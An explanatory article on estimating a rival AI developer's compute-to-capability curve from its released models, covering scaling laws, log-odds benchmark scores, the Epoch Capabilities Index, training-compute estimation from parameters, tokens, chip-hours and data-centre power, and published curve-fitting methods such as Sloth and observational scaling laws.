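# Estimating a rival AI developer's compute-to-capability curve from its released models

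## What the method tries to do and the ideas it rests on

A compute-to-capability curve is a fitted function that gives the expected test performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) model from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, a large language model released in August 2025. Developers fit these curves to their own models, and an outsider can try to estimate one for another developer's models.

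The outsider may be a government, an inspector working under a treaty, or a competing company. It can test the rival's public models as any customer can, and it knows roughly how much compute each one took, because the rival published the figure or somebody estimated it. It cannot test a model that the rival is still training or has finished but not released. For such a model it may have only a compute figure. So it uses the released models as calibration models, fits a curve of performance against compute to them, and uses that curve to predict the unreleased model's performance from its compute.

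The method works only if the rival keeps turning compute into capability at about the same rate from one generation of models to the next. A change in that rate is called drift. The released models must also be a fair guide to what the rival can do. There is usually some release lag, which is the time between a developer having a capability internally and outsiders being able to measure it in a public model.

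The method starts from compute mostly because outsiders can check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that compute providers can monitor how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data, whereas measuring capability may require access to sensitive details. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested very large training compute as an initial way to pick out models that might be dangerous before anyone has tested them, but added that data quality and new algorithms matter too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, repeats the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that using compute thresholds assumes a stable relationship between training and capability, which the evidence does not support. That objection is strongest against a single curve for the whole industry, because a curve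 for one developer has to hold only for that developer, and only as far as its next model or two.

### Scaling laws

The method rests on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In its first training stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is low when the model gave high probability to the text that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute. With a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, provided the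 developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the depth and width of the network hardly affected the loss within a wide range, so an outsider may lose little by not knowing a rival's exact design. But they trained all their models with one recipe on one collection of web text, and they warned that some of their constants depend on vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. A scaling law holds within a particular recipe, so a developer with better data or a better training method gets a different curve.

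Developers already use scaling laws to compare models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how researchers can use them to work out how much of the difference between two models is due to scale, and how another group's model compares with their own after accounting for scale. They might find, for example, that an improved approach improves performance as much as a 10% increase in model size would. An outsider wants to make the same comparison with much poorer data.

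### Why scores go onto a log-odds scale

Most people outside a laboratory care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and they usually judge that by a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored from 0% to 100%. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Small models all score near the bottom, and scores rise quickly with compute in the middle. The curve flattens near the top because few tasks are left to get right, whereas a straight line fitted to the same data would soon predict scores above 100%.

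To straighten the S-curve, the method converts each score to log-odds, also called the logit. If *y* is the share of tasks solved, the logit is ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. The conversion stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. This fits the observation that the last few points take the most compute. After the conversion, the curve is roughly a straight line that one can extend.

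Analysts usually correct the score for guessing before converting it to a logit, since random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options per question. Near 0% or 100%, a handful of questions can change the logit a lot, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A calibration model that has nearly saturated a benchmark therefore provides little information about the position of the fitted line.

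### Slope, offset, compute factor and residual

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits such a line to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression splits each model's log-odds score into parts due to compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder.

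Mertens and colleagues put the slope, which is the rise in log-odds with each tenfold increase in training compute, at 0.789. The developer offset is how far a developer's models lie above or below the common line at equal compute. They measured it relative to a reference group of small developers and got 0.282 for the Chinese company DeepSeek and 1.407 for Microsoft.

Suppose two developers release models in the same period. The first is a typical small developer whose model scores 30% after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and the second has DeepSeek's offset. The 30% is invented for this example, but the slope is the published one.

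| Training compute (FLOP) | Reference group | Developer with offset 0.282 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 30% | 36% |
| 10²⁵ | 49% | 56% |
| 10²⁶ | 67% | 73% |

An outsider who has tested this second developer's model at 10²⁴ FLOP and hears of a run at 10²⁵ would expect about 56%, compared with 49% from the common curve alone.

The same offset can be expressed as a multiplier on compute, called a compute factor. Dividing the offset by the slope gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute, 0.282 / 0.789 = 0.36, and 10 to that power is 2.3. So the second developer does with 1 FLOP what the reference group does with 2.3. Microsoft's offset corresponds to a factor of about 60. Compute factors are easy to picture, but they depend heavily on the slope. If the slope were half as steep, the factor of 2.3 would become 5.2, even though the scores were the same.

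Suppose the second developer's model at 10²⁴ FLOP really scored 42%, against the 36% on its line. The difference, 0.24 in log-odds, is the model residual, the part of a score that compute, release date and developer offset don't explain. It is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute. The outsider has to decide whether the next model will inherit it. It probably will if the developer has found a better training method, but it may not if the developer happened to tune this one model towards the kind of question in the test. The outsider can't tell which from one model. Mertens and colleagues gave each developer a single fixed offset for the whole period, so any improvement peculiar to one company over those years also ended up in the residuals, which can make drift hard to see. The residuals were large. Among the main developers, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient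 as models at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date.

### Capability indices

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, and models soon score near its maximum. There may be no test on which a rival's 2023 and 2026 models both get mid-range scores. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind it. The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

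The ECI is a latent score, meaning it is inferred from benchmark results rather than observed directly. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (separate from the slope of the compute curve). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score follows the same S-shape as before, rising from near zero towards 100% as capability increases, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast it rises. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the component tests, have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

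Epoch AI then estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, with a 90% interval around it. The joint estimate is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If enough models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the results show how much harder the hard one is. In mid-2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

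The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI fits new results jointly with old ones, so the scores of old models can shift slightly between editions. Anyone fitting a curve should therefore take all the points from one edition.

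The ECI is fitted without data on training compute, release date or developer, and this is its most useful property for the present purpose. If compute had gone into the index, a curve of the index against compute would partly reflect that input. Because it did not, Ho and colleagues could plot capability against the logarithm of compute without building in the result, and they found a roughly straight line. This plot needs no logit because the index already accounts for the S-shape. The slope and offset carry over, with ECI points in place of log-odds.

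Epoch AI's table of models shows why an outsider would want a separate offset for each developer. Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in July 2025, has an ECI of 147.4 and an estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, released six months later by the Chinese company Moonshot, has an ECI of 148.2 and used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 86 times less. General progress over those six months could explain part of the gap, as could error in the Grok 4 compute estimate, which Epoch AI marks as speculative. But the gap is wide enough to leave much to be explained by differences between the developers or between the two models.

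A single score per model also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Somebody worried about a rival's cyberattack capability should not rely on the general index, and Epoch AI publishes separate ones for cyber, mathematics and software engineering. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates the score and would look like efficiency in a fitted curve. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

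### Three uses

The simplest use is to predict a larger run that the rival has declared. The outsider extends the line to the run's known compute and gets an expected score with a margin of error. Extending the line is risky because the new run uses more compute than any calibration model.

The curve can also help inspectors judge what an undeclared training run could have produced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre might account for its chips' activities until too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. If inspectors do this and cannot account for 10²⁵ FLOP, they can use the curve to estimate the capability of a model trained with that much compute. They need the upper end of the range, because they want to know the most capable model they might have missed. In the example above, the developer's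 expected score at 10²⁵ FLOP was 56%. If the 41-fold spread found by Mertens and colleagues lies evenly on both sides of the curve, one model in ten performs as well as the curve predicts for at least 6.4 times its compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with a 6.4-fold advantage would score about 70%. One developer's main models might well scatter less around their own curve.

The third use of the curve is to let an outsider check whether a released model's score fits the compute that the rival earlier declared for its training run. A model that scores far above the rival's curve might have had more compute than the rival declared. It might also have come from a better method, or from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. With a spread like the one just described, the check can catch little besides gross understatement, because a rival that declared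 a sixth of its true compute would merely seem to have had a good result.

Other methods check a declaration more directly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses a training transcript, which records the settings, the data and snapshots of the model during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue receipts for every workload, so that the total could be compared with a data centre's full capacity. Both need the developer's cooperation or special hardware, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the mechanisms they review need years of research and development before they can be used. Comparing a score with a curve is less precise, but it is attractive because it needs only a public model and a compute figure.

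Searches of the research literature found no government, institute or verification proposal that describes or uses calibration to a particular developer. Proposals rely instead on the general link between compute and performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, notes that small differences in compute tend to go with small differences in performance, all else being equal. Scher and Thiergart come closest. They suggest that new work similar to observational scaling laws might help infer a model's general capabilities from information about its deployment. Observational scaling laws are curves fitted to models that other people have already trained.

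## How a rival's training compute becomes known

The outsider needs a compute figure for every calibration model and for the run it wants to predict, but developers rarely state one. If a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, the outsider can calculate the compute from them. If the developer reports how long its chips ran, the outsider can multiply that time by the chips' speed. For an undeclared run, the outsider can estimate compute only from what it can learn about the rival's chips, their power supply and the time available.

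### Counting parameters and tokens

The usual rule for a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. The model makes its prediction for each token in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many, which makes six in all. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, the organisation says it prefers this count to one based on hardware, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about how busy the chips were.

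Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only a few parts of the network work on any one token. For these sparse models the rule needs the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In its technical report DeepSeek (2024) says that it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

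6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would make DeepSeek look like a very inefficient developer.

Even with the right parameter count, the rule is approximate because it leaves out operations that don't involve parameters. Most of these are in the attention layers, where the model compares each token with others in the same sequence, and their number grows with the length of the sequence. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the training compute per token for four models at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. The table compares these figures with the rule's estimates, in billions of operations per token.

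| Model | Active parameters | Rule (6 × parameters) | Zhao and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (sparse) | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen-72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama-405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

The rule leaves out about 28 billion operations per token in each DeepSeek model. That would hardly matter in a dense model the size of Llama-405B, but it is a noticeable share of a sparse model's smaller total. An outsider who applies the rule to a developer that has moved from dense to sparse models will therefore slightly overestimate the developer's efficiency gain. For DeepSeek-V3, the rule puts pre-training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the full count of 250 billion operations per token gives 3.7 × 10²⁴, a small difference by the standards of most compute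 estimates.

### Checking the count against chip-hours

The other calculation for a declared run starts from the hardware:

compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large training runs.

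DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 is similar to Nvidia's H100 but has slower links between chips to comply with regulations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At that speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported time. The estimate from the parameter count was 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. The higher figure from Zhao and colleagues implies 39%, and both values are ordinary for a large run.

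An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the estimate from the parameter count. DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that in theory doubles the chip's speed. An outsider who knew this and applied 30–50% to the doubled peak would have done worse, estimating between 5.7 and 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, up to nearly three times the estimate from the parameter count, because DeepSeek's utilisation measured against that peak was only about 17%.

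The two calculations agree, so DeepSeek's published numbers are consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had understated only the chip-hours, by a factor of ten, the implied utilisation would have been an impossible 350%. But the 35% figure was derived from the comparison, and the outsider has no independent measurement of it. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, so anything from 15% of the BF16 peak to 35% of the 8-bit peak would also have seemed believable. Any claim between about 1.3 and 6.2 million chip-hours would therefore have passed this check.

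All the inputs also come from the same developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens or GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had reported half as many of both, the implied utilisation would still have been 35%.

The agreement also reveals little about how much compute DeepSeek used to arrive at the model. DeepSeek excludes earlier research and trial runs from its figures. It also used distillation from one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3, and the 5,000 chip-hours it lists for all post-training are probably too few to include training the R1 model. Adding post-training and a stage that taught V3 to handle longer texts brings the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. Raising the compute estimate in proportion gives 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Later models are trained with far more reinforcement learning,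 where compute is harder to count because the model generates attempts as well as training on them.

### How uncertain the published estimates are

Most outsiders will take their compute figures from Epoch AI's database instead of working through each technical report. Epoch AI gives every estimate one of three grades, each representing a 90% interval.

| Grade | Error range | Usual basis | Example (FLOP) | Range for the example |
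|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the details, or only utilisation is missing | DeepSeek-V3, 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Some important details are ambiguous | Kimi K2 Thinking, 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Epoch AI works from credible ranges for unreported chips and training time | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

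Taken literally, the last row allows GPT-5 to have used anywhere from less compute than DeepSeek-V3 to 600 times as much. Epoch AI applies these broad bands to many models, and the real uncertainty about one model can be much smaller. For DeepSeek-V3, a factor of 3 is probably too cautious if DeepSeek reported its token count honestly, since the two ways of counting operations differ by only 13%. The grade also reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade indicates.

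Epoch AI's confidence grades for compute estimates are not always consistent. Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the details came from second-hand reporting, but its table of models grades the GPT-4 estimate Likely. An outsider making a serious decision should recalculate the uncertainty interval for each calibration model from the underlying inputs. How much errors in the compute estimates affect a prediction depends on how the outsider fits the curve.

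Some published compute figures are useless for estimating a rival's compute-to-capability curve because they were inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates when almost nothing is known about a model's training. It fits curves of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads off how much compute the new model's scores would normally take. If an outsider used the result as a calibration point, the model would land near the common curve because its compute was derived from that curve. A developer that had reached high scores with little compute would appear to have used a lot of compute with average efficiency. Epoch AI warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field that identifies them.

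### Which developers disclose enough

Training compute is easiest to estimate for Chinese developers of open-weight models, because many of them publish both parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's table lists Confident estimates for DeepSeek-V3 (3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 (4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and Likely estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Alibaba did not release the weights of its larger Qwen3-Max, and the estimate for that model, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is only Speculative.

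The four open-weight models are within a factor of 1.4 of one another in estimated training compute, which is less than the error range on any of the estimates. An outsider can use them to help compare DeepSeek with Alibaba at one level of compute, but can learn very little from them about how performance rises with compute. That also requires much smaller or larger models.

Training compute is harder to determine for the American companies' models. Epoch AI has a Confident estimate for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, but OpenAI may train its flagship models quite differently, so this one is a doubtful guide to them. The table lists training compute as unknown for most closed models of 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It does include estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, but both are rated Speculative.

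There is no known public compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there have very probably been larger runs with no public compute figure. Anyone relying on public sources can therefore calibrate the curve much better for Chinese developers than for the American ones at the frontier.

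AI developers have become less open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores them out of 100 for what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics on which companies revealed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index's criteria and the addition of new companies. But some companies did disclose less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Meta, previously one of the more open companies, lost 29 points and, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

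Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little about how they trained it. Wan and colleagues give DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average score of only 30, although all three had released their flagship models' weights. An outsider estimating training compute needs the token count, which it cannot recover from the weights. A rival that wanted to prevent such estimates could keep releasing models and withhold that number.

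### Inferring an undeclared run from chips and power

When a developer doesn't disclose the details of a training run, outsiders don't know the number of parameters or training tokens, so they have to start from the hardware that could have carried it out. Epoch AI publishes data on chip sales and chip owners, and uses satellite images and building permits to track the power capacity of large data centres.

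A data centre's power capacity gives a rough count of its chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building loads, which makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A data centre with 100 megawatts could then hold about 73,000 H100s. If they all worked on one training run for 90 days at 30–50% utilisation, they would perform between 1.7 and 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than the estimate for GPT-5 and less than the one for Grok 4.

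How much compute a data center gets from each gigawatt depends on which chips it uses. OpenAI has disclosed having 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. So a gigawatt supported about 0.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 0.9 million at the end of 2025. An outsider who has measured a site's power but doesn't know the age of its chips could misestimate its compute by nearly a factor of two.

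A developer's spending provides a separate check on estimates of its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu assume, this would pay for 0.6 to 1.2 million chips running all year. That is reasonably consistent with OpenAI's capacity, which grew from about 0.4 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during the year. Spending figures can also be recent. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

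From evidence of this kind Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
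| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, and outsiders don't know how many are used instead for cloud customers or for recommending posts and advertisements.

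Ownership of a data centre is also a poor guide to who uses it in other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic one of its two Memphis sites, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Assigning every data centre to its owner would have credited that capacity to xAI instead of Anthropic.

These intervals are narrow compared with the error ranges on individual training runs, and the widest spans a factor of 2.7 from end to end. A developer's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its latest run because much of it goes to other uses. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), and most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's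 R&D compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion.

They found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs made up 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Both figures have wide error bars, and much of MiniMax's comes from an uncertain estimate for a single video model. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often and so get fewer operations per dollar.

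An outsider could still use the total as a ceiling, though a very high one. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 60 times the estimate for GPT-5. Knowing the average share of spending that goes to final training runs doesn't lower the ceiling for an undeclared run, because a developer can move chips from one kind of work to another. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final training runs by cutting the rest of its R&D compute by about a tenth, without changing the total that outsiders can estimate.

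## How a developer's curve is fitted and extended

Once the outsider has a compute figure and a test score for each of the rival's released models, it can fit the curve. A rival may have only three or four suitable models, which is too few to estimate both an offset and a slope with any precision. The outsider therefore usually has to rely partly on other developers' models, and the published methods differ mainly in how much they do so.

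### Three forms of the curve

Each method fits a straight line relating the log-odds of a benchmark score to the logarithm of training compute. The usual correction for guessing replaces the score with (score − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ is the share of questions a model would get right by chance. With four options per question, a score of 60% becomes 47%. In the equations below, *a* is an offset, *b* is a slope, *C* is training compute, and the subscript *f* marks a number specific to one model family. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way, such as Meta's three Llama-2 models.

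| Form | Equation | Numbers to estimate for 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Single curve (Owen) | logit = a + b × log₁₀ C | 2 |
| Shared slope (*Sloth*) | logit = a_f + b × log₁₀ C | 21 |
| Separate slopes (Ruan and colleagues) | logit = a_f + b_f × log₁₀ C | 40 |

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted a single curve per benchmark, with one offset and one slope, to models from many developers. Anyone can apply such a curve to a developer with no tested models, but it doesn't account for how efficient that developer is. In *Sloth* (2024), Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues found that fits without a term specific to the model family usually predicted poorly.

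At the other extreme, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gave every family its own offset and slope. (They write the equation for the error rate, which only reverses the signs.) This form can capture one developer's models improving faster with compute than everyone else's. But both numbers have to be estimated from that family's own models, and Ruan and colleagues point out that most families have only three to five. When they extrapolated from compute within one family, they typically needed at least five models, and even then they got accurate results on only one of the two tasks they tried with each family.

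*Sloth*, short for Skills Scaling Laws, lies between the two. It gives each family its own offset but fits one slope for all of them. The introduction's example of a developer with DeepSeek's offset uses this form.

All three forms leave a gap that matters to an outsider, because one developer can have several model families. Ruan and colleagues count Llama, Llama-2 and Llama-3 as three families although Meta made them all, so each generation gets a new offset. An outsider who applies the offset from a rival's last generation to its next one adds an assumption that the published methods don't make.

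None of the forms has a term for release date either. A developer's larger models tend to come out later, when its methods are also better, so a slope fitted across several generations includes some of the gain from better methods. The line may still predict the next model well if compute and methods keep improving together at the old pace. But it would overestimate the score of a secret run that used ten times the compute only a few months after the last release, because the methods would have had little time to improve.

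### Capability components and family-equivalent FLOPs

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for a few numbers that would summarise them, rather than fitting a curve to each benchmark separately. They used principal component analysis, which forms weighted combinations of the scores. The first combination captures as much of the variation between models as one number can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

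The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (mostly mathematics and code) and the third as programming. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the components compress many tests into a few numbers without using compute data.

They then related the components to compute and to performance on other tasks:

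component = θ_f × log C + ν_f

P = weighted sum of the components + constant

Here θ_f and ν_f are a family's slope and offset on one component, and *P* is the expected log-odds of success on some other task. The weights and the constant in the second equation are the same for every family, so families differ only in how efficiently their developers turn compute into the components. Within families whose models had similar training, the line for the first component explained more than 90% of the variation.

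The paper's headline predictions use only the second equation. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. This method requires test scores from a finished model, which an outsider doesn't have for an unreleased one. The outsider can still use the first equation, together with a way of comparing models that Ruan and colleagues call family-equivalent FLOPs.

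This measure is the compute that a reference family would need to match a given model. Because *P* is a weighted sum of components that are each linear in log *C*, *P* is linear in log *C* too within the reference family. If its slope there is *w* and its constant is *c*, then solving for compute gives

log (equivalent FLOP) = (P − c) / w

Ruan and colleagues use Llama-2 as the reference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with models prompted to reason step by step, their fit is

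logit = 2.04 × log₁₀ (Llama-2 FLOP / 10²¹) − 5.53

A model with an expected score of 50% therefore has a Llama-2 equivalent of 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If its developer trained it with 10²³ FLOP, its compute factor relative to Llama-2 is 5.1.

The conversion makes scores easier to interpret, but it gives a false sense of precision at high scores. The three Llama-2 models were trained with between 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An expected score of 80% converts to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ Llama-2 FLOP, three times the compute of the largest model, so the figure depends on the line continuing beyond that model.

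The slope also depends heavily on the task and on how models are asked to answer. With each tenfold increase in Llama-2 FLOP, the fitted logit rises by 1.09 on GSM8K when models answer directly, by 2.04 when they reason step by step, and by 5.5 on three-digit subtraction. An outsider therefore has to estimate the slope on the same test it wants to predict, given in the same way.

Compute left out of the count also inflates a model family's estimated efficiency. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP of training. Llama-2-7B scored 43.8% after 72 times as much. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the Phi models look so efficient because their compute figures exclude the compute used to generate their synthetic training text.

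### Estimating an offset from a single model

An outsider needs at least two models to fit a line with its own slope for one developer, and a third to learn anything about the scatter around that line. *Sloth* estimates its slopes from all the model families together, so a new family only requires an estimate of how far above or below the common line it lies, and one tested model is enough for that.

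The full version of *Sloth* is somewhat richer than the one-line equation in the table. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that a few underlying skills determine performance on all benchmarks, and that each skill depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *T*:

skill = a_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log T + β₃ (log N × log T)

The logit on each benchmark is then a weighted sum of the skills plus a constant for that benchmark. Only a_f differs between families. If β₁ equals β₂ and β₃ is zero, the skill depends only on *N* × *T*, which is proportional to compute, and the equation reduces to the shared-slope line.

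Because the benchmarks share skills, a new family adds few unknowns. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, each new family adds three parameters to *Sloth*, which can be estimated from a single model's 12 scores. Fitting a separate line to each benchmark would add 12 parameters per family if all families shared the same slopes, and 24 if each family had its own.

Splitting compute into parameters and tokens helps if the rival publishes both. In the fits by Maia Polo and colleagues, reasoning depends mostly on model size, while knowledge depends strongly on both model size and training tokens. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, they calculate that the best reasoning would come from 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens, and the most knowledge from 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Both token counts are at the limits of the range they allowed, so the exact figures mean little,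 but a developer can spend the same compute in very different ways.

Meta's own models differ in a similar way. Training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama-2-70B and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-70B scored higher on MMLU (70% against 66%), but Llama-3-8B, which was trained on over seven times as many tokens, scored higher on the coding benchmark HumanEval (38% against 30%). Some of that difference must come from changes in data and method between the two generations.

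For an undeclared run, the outsider can estimate only the total compute, so it can't use this refinement. It has to use the compute-only line, and the hidden model may be better at some skills and worse at others than that line predicts.

*Sloth* is more useful when the outsider cares about a task that few models have attempted. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted Llama-3-70B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, without using any of its results. They estimated the model's skills from its size and training data, using the smaller Llama-3 model to set the family's offset. Then they used other models' results to convert those skills into a score. Somebody worried about cyberattacks could do the same with a cyber benchmark, although errors from the two steps would add up.

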